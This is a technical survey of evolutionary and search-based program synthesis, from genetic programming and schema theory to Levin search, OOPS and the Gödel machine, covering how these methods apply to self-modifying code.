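# Evolutionary and Search-Based Program Synthesis: What It Can and Cannot Do for Self-Modifying Code

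## How programs can be evolved

Evolutionary program synthesis produces computer programs by repeated variation and selection. A computer generates variants of a program, scores each one by running it on a set of tests, and builds the next variants from those that scored well. The method is a branch of program synthesis, the automatic production of programs that meet a specification. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, and for most of that time the variants came from random changes, as they still do in genetic programming (GP), the classical form of the method. In the 2020s, systems appeared in which a large language model writes the variants. Both kinds are relevant to self-modifying code because the program that makes the changes can also be the program being changed.

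### Programs, tests and the loop

Programs can be evolved because they are data. Source code is text and machine code is a string of numbers, so one program can replace part of another and run the result. Blind edits usually do damage, though, so making thousands of them requires a test that can identify the improvements with little computation.

Candidate programs can be scored with tests. In *Teach Your Computer to Program Itself*, Buontempo (2021) evolved a solution to FizzBuzz, an interview exercise in which a program prints the numbers from 1 to 100 but replaces multiples of three with "Fizz", multiples of five with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". She specified the program with eight tests, such as that every third result contains "Fizz" and that the position of every "Buzz" is divisible by five. A candidate's score was the number of tests it passed. The procedure that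 runs and scores a candidate is called the evaluator, and the score is the candidate's fitness. A graded score is far more useful than a simple pass or fail because almost every early candidate is wrong, and selection depends on ranking them.

Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, describe a loop that comes down to this:

1. Create a population of programs at random from a fixed stock of building blocks.
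2. Run every program and score it.
3. Select parents by a rule that favours the better programs.
4. Make new programs from the parents, by crossover (joining parts of two parents), mutation (changing one parent) or plain copying.
5. Return to step 2 with the new programs, until one is good enough or the budget runs out.

Some systems also keep an archive of past candidates, including ones that were never the best, and can choose later parents from it. The loop is not guaranteed to succeed.

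The loop was in use before it was called genetic programming. In *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (1965), Fogel, Owens and Walsh ran it with a single parent. They mutated a finite-state machine (a simple device that steps between a fixed set of states as inputs arrive), scored parent and offspring on the same history, and kept the better one as the next parent. Their book, *Artificial intelligence through simulated evolution*, followed in 1966. In 1985, Nichael Cramer published evolved programs in two small purpose-built languages. John Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* did most to establish the field in its standard form, where each program is a tree.

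### A run worked by hand

*Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a page on the website of Koza's company, explains the method with the toy problem of finding an expression that matches x² + x + 1 between −1 and 1, using only the formula's values. Poli and colleagues use the same problem. Five data points are enough to work through the example on paper. Programs are built from x, constants, addition, subtraction, multiplication and a "protected" division, written %, which returns 1 when the divisor is zero. Suppose the random start produces the four programs below. A program's error is the sum of the distances between its outputs and the targets.

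| Program | x = −1 | x = −0.5 | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Target* | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 3 | |
| x + 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| x² + 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 7.5 |

To pick a parent by tournament, draw two different programs at random and keep the one with the lower error. There are six possible pairs. The program x + 1 wins three of them, x² + 1 wins two, the constant 2 wins one and x wins none. So mediocre programs still get some chance to breed. A tournament also ignores how large the winning margin is, which, as Poli and colleagues point out, stops one extraordinarily good program from swamping the next generation with its children. (Other rules exist, among them lexicase selection, which compares candidates on one test at a time.)

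Say the first tournament draws x² + 1 and 2, and the second draws x + 1 and x. The winners are x² + 1 and x + 1. As trees, with a harmless "− 0" that the random start happened to leave in the second parent, they look like this:

```
first parent      second parent     child

    +                 -                 +
   / \               / \               / \
  1   *             +   0             1   *
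     / \           / \                   / \
    x   x         x   1                 +   x


/ \
                                      x   1
```

Subtree crossover picks a random node in each parent tree and replaces the subtree at the first node with a copy of the subtree at the second. Here it picks the left-hand x in the first parent and the + in the second. The child computes 1 + (x + 1)x, which is x² + x + 1, and its error is zero.

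That result was only moderately lucky. Each parent has five nodes, so this pair has 25 possible children. Six of them are exact, which is a higher share than most real problems would give. Seven have the better parent's error of 2.5, another seven have the weaker parent's error of 3, and five are worse than both.

Mutation needs only one parent. For example, it can delete the leaf 2 from the constant program, whose tree is 2 + 0, and grow a random subtree in its place. If the new subtree is x % x, the program always returns 1, and its error falls from 4.5 to 3. If the new subtree is the constant −3 instead, the error rises to 22.5.

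Real runs are much bigger. Poli and colleagues advise a population of at least 500 and usually ten to fifty generations. Crossover traditionally produces 90% of the children. Buontempo used 4,000 programs and 75 generations to evolve FizzBuzz. The winning program had 81 nodes, including a good deal of pointless code, and she reports that evolving it took considerably longer than writing the program by hand.

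### Evaluator overfitting

Many formulas can fit the same five points. For example, adding x(x² − 1)(x² − 0.25) to the target formula doesn't change its value at any of the five, because the extra term is zero at each. The evaluator above would therefore give the new formula a perfect score, even though it returns 29.5 at x = 2, where the correct value is 7.

*Search-based Program Synthesis* (Alur, Singh, Fisman and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example of an incorrect program that passes every test tried so far. The task is to find a function that returns the larger of two integers, and the inputs tried are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The expression x + y gives the right answer for all three, but for (1, 1) it returns 2 instead of 1.

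Evaluator overfitting is a gain in score that does not carry over to unseen tests or to the real goal. Every method that builds on scores is vulnerable to it, and a stronger search only finds the gaps in the tests sooner. Alur and colleagues describe one good remedy, in which a verifier checks the candidate against a logical statement of the requirement for all inputs, and any input on which the candidate fails is added to the tests for the next round. In their example, adding the counterexample (1, 1) leads directly to the correct program. But the method needs a logical statement of the requirement, which most software does not have.

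### Ways of writing a program down

How a system stores its programs determines which edits are easy. In a tree, any subtree can replace any other, so crossover can move whole sub-expressions without breaking the syntax. This works only if every function accepts whatever any other function returns and none of them crashes, a property Koza named closure. Protected division, which returns a value even when the divisor is zero, exists for this reason. Because of this requirement, tree-based GP mostly evolves formulas in a small special-purpose language rather than the kind of programs people write.

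The choice of building blocks matters just as much, because search can only find programs that the blocks can express. Arithmetic on x and a few constants can approximate the exponential function but never equal it. Buontempo had a milder version of this problem with that FizzBuzz program. Her system did not find the numbers 3, 5 and 15 by itself, so she supplied part of the solution, in the form of ready-made tests for divisibility by each.

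A linear representation stores a program as a list of instructions that read and write registers, much like machine code. Mutation is trivial because it only has to change one instruction or register, and later instructions can reuse an intermediate result that a tree would have to recompute. Crossover can be harder. Langdon records in *Genetic Programming entries for Nichael Lynn Cramer* that Cramer's first language, a list of statements that called one another, had problems with crossover. Cramer's second language replaced each call with the called statement itself, which made each program a tree.

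Stack languages avoid the closure problem differently. Push, which Lee Spector designed for evolution, keeps a separate stack for each type of data. An instruction takes its inputs from the stacks and puts its result back, and if an input is missing, it does nothing. Almost any sequence of instructions therefore runs, and a program can freely mix numbers, text and true-or-false values. Code can also be stored on a stack, so a Push program can build and run new code as it runs.

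A grammar is a set of rules for what may appear where in a program. Candidates that follow the rules are valid programs, and they can be written in an ordinary programming language. But a grammar can also exclude every correct program. In a task to find the larger of two integers, Alur and colleagues first allow only sums of the inputs and constants, and no such expression works. Once the grammar allows "if … then … else", a short solution exists.

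### Other searches over programs

The survey *Program Synthesis* lists four common families of methods for finding a program: enumeration, constraint solving, deduction from examples, and stochastic search, which includes evolutionary methods such as genetic programming (GP).

Enumeration tries all programs in order of size. Alur and colleagues describe a version that discards any expression whose outputs on the current examples match those of an earlier one. This saves a lot of work, but the number of programs still grows exponentially with length. Constraint solving expresses the search for a program that satisfies the specification as a logical formula, runs a general-purpose solver on it, and translates the solver's answer back into a program, as described in the University of Oregon's *Program Synthesis lecture03*.

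Random local search is the method closest to evolution, and its best-known use is in superoptimisers, tools that look for the fastest possible version of a short piece of machine code. An early superoptimiser by Massalin used enumeration and reached sequences of 12 instructions, but only with 10 to 15 instruction types. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up guaranteed completeness and used a large share of the nearly 400 types in a modern processor. Their system, STOKE, holds one program at a time and tries a random change to it. Each program gets a score, where lower is better, that combines its estimated running time with the number of output bits that differ from the original program's on a set of tests. STOKE keeps any change that lowers the score, and keeps one that raises it by Δ with probability exp(−βΔ), where β is a constant, so the search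 can move on from a program that no single change improves.

STOKE uses tests to guide its search and a formal validator to check the promising results. The validator judges correctness directly, but it managed fewer than 100 checks a second, too few to guide the search. STOKE's version of a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than the output of a standard compiler at full optimisation, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version. The method handles only code without loops.

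Evolution adds a population and crossover between its members. The benefit of these additions is less obvious than the biological vocabulary makes it seem. Poli and colleagues cite experiments from the 1990s in which mutation with simple hill climbing matched or outperformed crossover on some problems.

### When a language model writes the variants

All the methods described so far choose edits at random. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) relied less on chance by using gradient descent to tune STOKE's search to reduce the expected cost after a fixed number of steps.

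In systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes the new variants. Its prompt contains one or more parent programs, often with their scores and a description of the task. Only step 4 of the loop has to change, but the model has been trained on a vast amount of human code, so most of its edits run, many of them make sense, and the programs can be in Python or C++ instead of a handful of arithmetic operations. Each variant takes far more computation than a random subtree swap, so a run can try fewer of them. Success is also harder to interpret, because the program may have come from the search or from something similar in the model's training data. General code also allows more ways to score well without doing the task, so the quality of the evaluator matters at least as much as before.

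### What the search changes

The loop can act on three quite different targets, and talk of "self-improving" systems often runs them together.

The search usually evolves a program separate from itself, such as the FizzBuzz solution or the OpenSSL routine. Finding those programs did not improve the search. But if the evolved program is one the search depends on, such as a routine used to train or run the model, the gain also improves the search, at first by making it faster or cheaper.

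A system can also change its own scaffold, meaning the code, prompts and tools that turn a base model into an agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a coding agent that edits its own code. One improvement can help with the next because the modified agent makes the next edit. The base model stays the same, however, so any limits it sets remain.

The remaining target is the weights of the model that proposes the changes. Altering them changes the source of variation, and normally requires training rather than editing a text file. Earlier work applied the idea on a smaller scale. In *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines*, for example, Fogel, Angeline and Fogel gave each evolving machine parameters that partly determined how it would distribute its new trials.

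Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own code, scaffold or weights. It counts as recursive self-improvement only if each improvement makes the system better at finding the next. An agent that edits its scaffold and then passes more coding tests has modified itself. Finding out whether it has also become better at making such edits requires measuring its later edits separately.

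## What theory says about searching the space of programs

### How many programs there are

A genetic programming run tests very few of the possible programs. Buontempo's FizzBuzz run scored about 300,000. By comparison, four two-argument functions and five terminals (the inputs and constants at the leaves) can form about 1.6 × 10²⁷ different trees of 31 nodes. Each tree has 15 functions and 16 leaves, so the total is the product of 9,694,845 possible shapes, 4¹⁵ ways to choose the functions and 5¹⁶ ways to choose the leaves. A computer testing a billion trees a second would need about 50 billion years to test them all. Adding two nodes would multiply the total by 73, and the winning FizzBuzz program had more than twice as many nodes as these 31-node trees.

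The total overstates the difficulty, because many trees compute the same thing (x + 1 and 1 + x, for example). The difficulty of a blind search depends on the share of programs that solve the problem. According to Langdon, above some threshold size, the proportion of programs that compute any given function hardly changes with length, although the number of programs keeps growing exponentially. Allowing longer programs therefore adds solutions without making it easier to find one by chance.

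A search does better than chance only if selection supplies information about where the solutions are. Suppose exactly one of the 1.6 × 10²⁷ trees is right. If the score is only pass or fail, each failure rules out one tree. If the score instead counted the nodes that match the answer, a search could start from any tree of the right shape, try the three other functions at each function node and the four other terminals at each leaf, and finish within 109 further tests. Real evaluators fall between these extremes. They score a program's output rather than its resemblance to the answer, so a program one edit away from correct can score very badly.

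### The schema theorem and building blocks

John Holland's schema theorem, from 1975, was an early attempt to explain mathematically what selection and crossover achieve together. It concerns genetic algorithms, which evolve fixed-length strings of 0s and 1s. A schema is a pattern such as 1\*0\*, where \* matches either bit. White (2014), in *An Overview of Schema Theory*, gives a version for a system in which a string's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, crossover cuts two parents at the same random place and swaps the tails, and mutation flips single bits:

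```
E[m(H,t+1)]  ≥  m(H,t) × f(H,t)/F(t) × (1 − c × d(H)/(ℓ−1)) × (1 − u)^o(H)
```

- H is the schema, and t is the generation.
- m(H,t) is the number of strings in the population that match H, and E[ ] is an expected value.
- f(H,t) is the average fitness of those matching strings, and F(t) is the average fitness of the population.
- c is the probability of crossover, and u is the probability that mutation flips a given bit.
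- ℓ is the length of the strings.
- d(H), the defining length, is the distance between the first and last fixed positions of H, so d(H)/(ℓ−1) is the share of cuts that fall inside the pattern.
- o(H), the order, is the number of fixed positions.

For example, let ℓ be 21, c be 0.7 and u be 0.01, and take a schema with three fixed positions, ten copies and fitness 20% above average. If the three positions are adjacent, the expected number of copies in the next generation is at least 10.8. If they span a distance of 18, the lower bound drops to 4.3, because most crossover cuts then fall between the fixed positions.

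Short, low-order schemata with above-average fitness are called building blocks, and the building-block hypothesis is that good genetic algorithms work by combining them into better and better solutions. The theorem doesn't prove this. It bounds the expected number of copies of each block, but has no term for the effect of combining two blocks in one string, which can be bad even when both blocks are good. The bound also covers only one generation. A schema's fitness is an average over the current population, which selection keeps changing, so we can't assume that its early growth rate will continue and make its growth exponential.

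White distinguishes the hypothesis from a stronger version, in which the algorithm should converge to whichever class of strings has the best average fitness over the whole space. Experiments count against the stronger version. White gives the milder version a rather weak defence, that it is vague enough for some readings of it to be true.

Programs add a further difficulty because what a fragment contributes depends on the code around it. Early researchers disagreed about what a schema in a program tree was. Some definitions allowed the same fragment to occur several times in one program, which made schemas awkward to count. Riccardo Poli and Langdon fixed this in 1997 by defining a schema as a tree of a given shape with some nodes left open.

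Poli then replaced the lower bound with an equation, extending work by others on bit strings. The version for strings, without mutation, shows what the bound had left out:

```
α(H,t) = (1 − c) × p(H,t) + c × average over cuts i of [ p(Lᵢ,t) × p(Rᵢ,t) ]
```

Here α(H,t) is the probability that a new string matches H, and p is the probability that selection picks a parent matching a given schema. Lᵢ keeps the part of H to the left of cut i and has \* everywhere else, and Rᵢ does the same for the right. In a population that is half 10 and half 01, all equally fit, no string matches 11, so Holland's theorem gives a lower bound of zero copies. But a selected parent matches 1\* and \*1 with probability 0.5 each, so when c is 0.7, the chance that a new string is 11 is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 17.5%.

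Poli and McPhee (2003), in *General Schema theory for genetic programming with subtree-swapping crossover*, extended exact schema theory to trees and to almost every crossover that swaps subtrees, including Koza's. This answered the complaint that schema theory ignored everything crossover creates, but it did not support the simple account of building blocks. White reports that when Poli and Langdon tracked schemata through real runs in 1998, the building blocks did not multiply exponentially, or even steadily, though the two suspected that small populations were partly responsible. The exact equations also hold for any fitness scores, including random ones, so they cannot by themselves explain why GP solves some problems and fails at others.

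### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no explanation can do without facts about the problems. Let f be a problem, meaning an assignment of a score to every candidate. Let a and b be any two search algorithms, m the number of different candidates tested, and d a particular sequence of m scores. Then, with both sums running over every possible f,

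```
Σ P(d | f, m, a)  =  Σ P(d | f, m, b)
```

Averaged over all possible problems, all search algorithms have the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores. Hill climbing therefore does no better on average than hill descending or random search.

An example with three programs, A, B and C, shows why. Each can score 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems. A scores 1 in four of them, and in those four B and C each score 1 twice, so A's score doesn't help in choosing which program to test next.

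The theorem assumes a finite number of candidates and scores, which is true of anything on a computer. It counts only tests of new candidates and measures performance by the scores found, ignoring running time. Its strong assumption is that every function f gets equal weight. Nearly all of those functions are patternless lists of scores, so no method could learn anything from its earlier tests on them.

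If some problems are likelier than others, the chance of getting d is Σ P(d | f, m, a) × P(f), where P(f) is the probability of facing problem f. An algorithm does well when it succeeds on problems with high P(f), which Wolpert and Macready describe geometrically as being aligned with the problems. A method can therefore work well in practice without contradicting the theorem. Wolpert and Macready also warn that the existence of structure doesn't justify any particular algorithm; someone has to know what the structure is and build it into the search. People often leave this warning out when they answer the theorem by saying that real problems have structure.

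Program search certainly has some structure. Igel and Toussaint (2004) explain in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* that all algorithms perform equally on a uniform average over a set of problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives another problem in the set. Scores that come from running programs on tests fail this condition. For example, the programs x + 1 and 1 + x must always score the same, so a shuffle that gives them different scores does not produce a possible problem. Poli, Graff and McPhee (2009) proved in *Free lunches for function and program induction* that free lunches exist for a variety of practical program-search problems. This means only that some algorithms beat others by some measure, not that genetic programming is among the better ones.

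There are direct proofs that GP succeeds on very simple targets. *(1+1) Genetic Programming With Functionally Complete Instruction Sets Can Evolve Boolean Conjunctions* (2023) shows that a one-parent version can learn the AND or the OR of n true-or-false inputs with arbitrarily low error. Part of the proof is that while the program is still clearly wrong, the tests very probably detect every harmful mutation, so selection rejects it.

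*Evolving Boolean Functions with Conjunctions and Disjunctions via Genetic Programming* (2019) suggests that GP is unlikely to reach exactly zero error on AND, or on most other non-trivial problems, using a number of tests polynomial in n, unless someone tailors the tests to the problem. For example, if the target is the AND of 50 variables, a program that checks only 20 of them is wrong on about one input in a million, so 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of catching the error.

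### Rugged and flat landscapes

Researchers often picture the search space as a landscape, in which each program is a point, each possible edit is a step to a neighbouring point, and height is fitness. On a smooth slope, a search that accepts only improvements reaches the top. On a rugged landscape, a small edit can change the score drastically, and the search gets stuck on a minor peak where any one edit lowers the score. On a plateau, neighbouring programs all score the same, so selection cannot favour any of them. The landscape's shape depends on the representation and the edits as well as on the problem. The picture does not work for crossover, where a step depends on two parents.

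Program space tends to be both rugged and flat. Krawiec, Swan and O'Reilly note in *Behavioral Program Synthesis* that a tiny edit can transform a program's behaviour, while a major one can change nothing. Edits that don't change the score are called neutral, and measurements on real software have also found many of them. Neutrality can help, because a search that accepts equal scores can drift across a plateau until it reaches a program that a further edit can improve, but it has no guidance while it drifts.

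Langdon's study of the Santa Fe trail, a standard GP test problem, shows how little guidance fitness scores can give a search. The evolved program steers a simulated ant along a twisting trail of 89 food pellets, and its score is the number of pellets eaten. The 12 shortest solutions have 11 nodes each. Changing any one node leaves a program that eats at most 36 pellets, and usually fewer than 24, so a hill climber gets almost no sign that a solution is one change away. Many programs with middling scores have no fitter neighbour. Langdon also looked for building blocks in the short programs and found none, though he wondered whether the problem was too simple to have any. The best-scoring schemata contained no solutions, and some components of the real solutions scored below average.

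By Langdon's figures, Koza's GP needed about 450,000 program tests to solve the ant problem, while random sampling of 18-node programs needed 400,000. This suggests that selection contributed very little, but the comparison is a bit unfair to GP because nobody knows in advance that 18 nodes is a good length. Random sampling of 500-node programs needed 4.7 million tests, and random sampling using GP's usual method for creating its first population needed 15 million.

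Search can still succeed on a misleading fitness landscape. In another of Langdon's problems, the goal is to produce the largest possible value from addition, multiplication and the constant 0.5 in a tree of limited depth. Early on, addition scores better (0.5 + 0.5 is 1, while 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25), so selection removes multiplication from the population, although the best trees need it near the root, where the numbers are large. Even so, Langdon found GP exponentially better than random search.

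### Bloat

GP populations also have a habit that nobody designed into them. After some generations the average program starts to grow quickly, usually with no matching gain in fitness. This is bloat, and it makes programs slow to run, hard to read and often worse on new data. Four explanations compete:

- McPhee and Miller argued in 1995 that a program leaves more descendants if its children behave as it does. Padding helps, because crossover then often lands somewhere harmless.
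- Soule and Foster pointed to inactive code, which tends to sit in small subtrees low in the tree. Replacing one of these doesn't hurt the child, and the piece that goes in is on average bigger than the piece that came out.
- Langdon and Poli argued that long programs of any given fitness simply outnumber short ones, so the search drifts towards them.
- Dignum and Poli noticed that subtree crossover keeps producing very small programs, which are mostly useless. Selection discards them, and the average size of the parents rises.

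Poli and McPhee derived a size-evolution equation from exact schema theory. For crossovers that treat the two parents symmetrically, the expected mean program size in the next generation is Σ s × p(s,t), where s is a program size and p(s,t) is the probability that selection picks a parent of that size in generation t. If half the programs have 5 nodes and half have 15, the mean is 10. If selection picks the larger ones 60% of the time, the expected next mean is 11. These crossovers affect the mean only by changing which programs are available for selection, so any explanation of program growth that relies on crossover alone must be wrong.

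All four explanations can be stated in a way that passes this test, and researchers have not agreed on one. Some later evidence favours McPhee and Miller's explanation. In the very long runs described in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017), 90% of the parents that passed their root node to an unsuccessful child were smaller than average, as expected if large programs survive crossover better.

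The usual remedy for bloat subtracts k × s from each program's fitness, where s is the program's size and k is a constant. If k is too small, the bloat continues, and if it is too large, the population shrinks to tiny, useless programs. The equation suggests instead setting k to the covariance of size and fitness divided by the variance of size, and recalculating it every generation. This removes the linear correlation between size and fitness and keeps the mean size roughly steady.

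### Errors that never reach the output

Langdon's information-loss argument gives a reason to think that long programs are harder to evolve than short ones, which would make bloat more than a nuisance. A deterministic operation can't create information about its inputs, and most operations destroy some. AND, for instance, returns 0 for three of its four possible input pairs. These losses accumulate as values pass up a tree, and *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* describes large evolved trees containing whole subtrees whose output is constant. Any edit below the root of such a subtree has no effect on the program's result.

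An error can disappear even where nothing is constant. If one input to an AND is wrong, the output is wrong only when the other input is 1. If every such neighbouring input is 1 half the time, independently of the rest, an error d levels below the root reaches the output with probability 1/2ᵈ on each test. At a depth of 20, a set of 64 tests has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of exposing the error. Each extra level of depth doubles the number of tests needed to keep the same chance.

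An edit deep in a program can have no effect on the program's output. This helps reliability but hinders evolution, because improvements are as likely to be lost as errors. As programs grow, most edits no longer change the test scores, so the fitness landscape flattens.

How fast errors are lost depends on the operations. Exclusive-or and integer addition pass on every error that affects only one input. In Langdon's mathematical models of simple computers, the effect of a single mutation on the output generally falls at least in inverse proportion to program length once programs are long enough, which may mean exponentially long. For two very simple machines, one that only counts up and down and one that only flips bits, the effect on fitness doesn't depend on length.

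The evaluator then discards most of the information that does reach the output. Krawiec and colleagues give the example of a small circuit problem with 64 tests. The output can take 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, but the search receives a single number from 0 to 64, which carries about 6 bits. They propose recording intermediate values as the program runs and rewarding programs whose intermediate values help predict the right answer. This can detect useful code before the rest of the program uses it, but it requires a way to tell which intermediate values are useful.

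### What a learned prior changes

A language model trained on existing code brings a prior, meaning that it proposes some programs far more often than others. This changes the counting argument a great deal. If the correct programs together have probability q of being the next proposal, independent attempts need 1/q tries on average, however many other programs exist. A model for which q is one in a million needs about a million attempts, even in a space of 10²⁷ trees. (Levin search, covered in the next section, takes its prior from program length instead.)

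In Wolpert and Macready's terms, training on human code aligns the search with the problems people actually have. Their theorem still holds. Because probabilities add up to one, raising the probability of familiar programs lowers that of unfamiliar ones. If the solution looks like nothing in the training data, q can be lower than under blind sampling.

The landscape also changes because its shape depends on the available edits. A model can rewrite ten lines at once and cross a gap that no single-node change could. It can also take steps that the score doesn't reward. Krawiec and colleagues give the example of finding the median of a list, which a human programmer knows to sort first. Ordinary GP gives no credit for a program that sorts correctly and then returns the wrong element, but a model trained on human code is likely to propose sorting anyway.

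A model can sometimes find a deep error by reading the source, without seeing its effect on the output, but the evaluator is still limited. If the tests couldn't detect the error, they won't detect the repair either, and selection based only on the score will rank the repaired program equal to the broken one.

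## What theory says about programs that rewrite themselves

Leonid Levin's 1973 universal search favours short programs rather than the familiar ones a language model favours. It is far too slow for most purposes, but it has a guarantee that genetic programming lacks, and the best-known theoretical designs for self-rewriting programs build on it.

### Levin search

Levin search runs all possible programs in parallel and checks their outputs. A program p that is l(p) bits long gets a fraction 2^−l(p) of the computing time, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program gets half that. An ordinary computer can do this in phases. Phase i runs every program shorter than i bits for 2^(i − l(p)) steps, so each phase doubles the time for the programs already running and adds programs one bit longer.

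Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the bound on the total time:

```
total time  ≤  2^l(p) × (running time of p + time to check its answer)
```

The bound holds for every program p that solves the problem, and nobody has to know p in advance. The factor 2^l(p) depends on the length of p but not on the size of the problem instance, so theorists can call the search optimal up to a constant factor.

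The trouble with Levin search is its constant factor, which is about 1.1 trillion for a 40-bit program, the length of only five characters of ordinary text. The bound on search time is about 13 days if the program takes a microsecond to run and check, and about 35,000 years if it takes a second. Each extra bit doubles these times. Levin search also needs a quick, exact check of each answer, and it doesn't use partial scores, so a nearly correct program helps the search no more than a useless one.

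Hutter's own algorithm reduces the multiplying factor to 5. It searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast, and spends most of its time running the program with the best proven time limit. But it adds a fixed amount of computing time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

Training data can also shrink the factor. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, prove that the largest possible speed-up from training is exponential in the information that the data share with the solution. If the data supplied 30 of the 40 bits, for example, the factor could fall from about a trillion to, at best, about a thousand. The proof covers tasks where a checker can verify any answer, and it does not measure how much speed-up language models achieve in practice.

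### Reusing earlier solutions

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* extends Levin search to a sequence of tasks. The system, OOPS, freezes each successful program in memory. On the next task, it spends half its time on the latest successful program and extensions of it, and the other half on programs built from scratch. Either kind can call the frozen programs, or copy and edit them. A program can also change the probabilities of its own next instructions, which alters the search as it runs. Hardware overheads aside, OOPS takes at most about eight times as long as an ideal search with the same initial bias.

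Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. In a week, the system failed to get past three disks. He then had it start with easier tasks, which were to write n ones followed by n twos, for n up to 30. OOPS found a short recursive program for these in about 0.3 days, and a few days later it had a general Hanoi solver, which it ran on every case up to 30 disks (over a billion moves). The Hanoi solver began by raising the probability of the instructions used in the earlier program, rather than calling that program. These first three instructions made the rest of the solver roughly 1,000 times quicker to find.

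This is a real but small case of a search improving its own search procedure. Schmidhuber chose the easier tasks himself and raised the starting probabilities of several useful instructions by hand. OOPS does not invent practice tasks, and useful code becomes harder to find as frozen programs accumulate. Search time also still grows exponentially with program length. Schmidhuber estimates that a Sun-sized computer working at the limits of physics might take a minute to find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps, but 300-bit programs of this kind would stay out of reach for centuries.

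### The Gödel machine

The outer procedure of OOPS is fixed. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a design in which the machine can rewrite all of its software, including the part that decides on rewrites. It works like this:

1. The initial code has two parts that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, which need not be good, and the other is a proof searcher.
2. The code contains axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the initial code itself. They also define the machine's utility, such as the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.
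3. The proof searcher uses a form of Levin search to run small programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only with an axiom, a correct inference or a recorded observation of the machine's own state, so they cannot produce an invalid one. They also propose rewrites.
4. The searcher looks for a proof that running a proposed rewrite at a stated time gives higher utility than leaving the code alone at that time.
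5. If it finds one and the stated time has not passed, the machine runs the rewrite. The rewrite can replace the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and even the definition of utility, but a new definition has to be better by the old one.

To pass the comparison in step 4, a rewrite must beat keeping the current code and continuing to search for other rewrites. Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. A proposed rewrite takes an hour to install, during which the machine earns nothing. It then raises earnings to 11 points an hour but deletes the proof searcher. The machine would earn 1,089 points with this rewrite, compared with 1,000 if it never changed. But suppose the searcher, left alone, would find a better rewrite after 5 hours, which also takes an hour to install and raises earnings to 12 points an hour. Waiting for it would yield 50 + 94 × 12, or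 1,178 points. The first rewrite therefore fails the condition, even though it would earn more than never changing the code.

Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal in the sense that starting it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one, even if a better program exists. The guarantee is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial searcher. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true. If they describe the environment consistently but falsely, a valid proof could show that a harmful rewrite is useful.

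### Why useful proofs are rare

Two famous theorems limit the Gödel machine, though by less than people often suppose.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by Barkley Rosser, shows that every consistent formal system has statements it can neither prove nor disprove, provided it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. The machine could therefore ignore some useful rewrites because it can never prove that they are useful. The theorem doesn't show that this is true of any particular rewrite, or of most rewrites.

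Rice's theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, such as returning 0 for every input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. We can still prove that individual programs have it, as with the one-line program "return 0", which returns 0 for every input. The theorem also doesn't cover every question about a program's behaviour. For instance, we can find out whether a program halts within 1,000 steps on a given input by running it for that many steps. Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem relies on infinite domains, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime.

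The practical obstacles matter more. To prove that a rewrite will make a coding agent more useful, the machine needs axioms about the jobs it will get and what counts as doing them well, and nobody knows how to write those. Using probabilities helps only partly, because the axioms must then specify which probability distributions are possible. Searching for a proof also takes a lot of computation. A proof-writing program of 20 instructions, each drawn from a set of 70 equally likely ones, has a starting probability of about 1 in 10³⁷.

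Proofs are easiest to find when the claim is narrow. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The speedup is worth the tiny overhead of the change under almost any utility function. STOKE's validator also checked a narrow claim, that two pieces of code give the same results.

Schmidhuber argues that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, humans cannot do much either. I doubt many programmers would agree, since they adopt unproven changes every day after testing them.

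### Yampolskiy's limits on self-improvement

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) collects the arguments against unlimited recursive self-improvement. These arguments differ greatly in strength.

Some limits on self-improvement rest on established results. Physics limits how much computation a given amount of matter can do, although Yampolskiy notes that present machines are probably very far from that limit. Some problems also leave no room for improvement once they are solved. For example, a program that plays perfect checkers cannot play it better. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system of the kind described above can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. A consistent system therefore cannot adopt the general rule that everything it proves is true. This makes it awkward for a machine to approve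 a successor merely because the successor will act on proofs in the same system, though it can still approve particular successors on other grounds.

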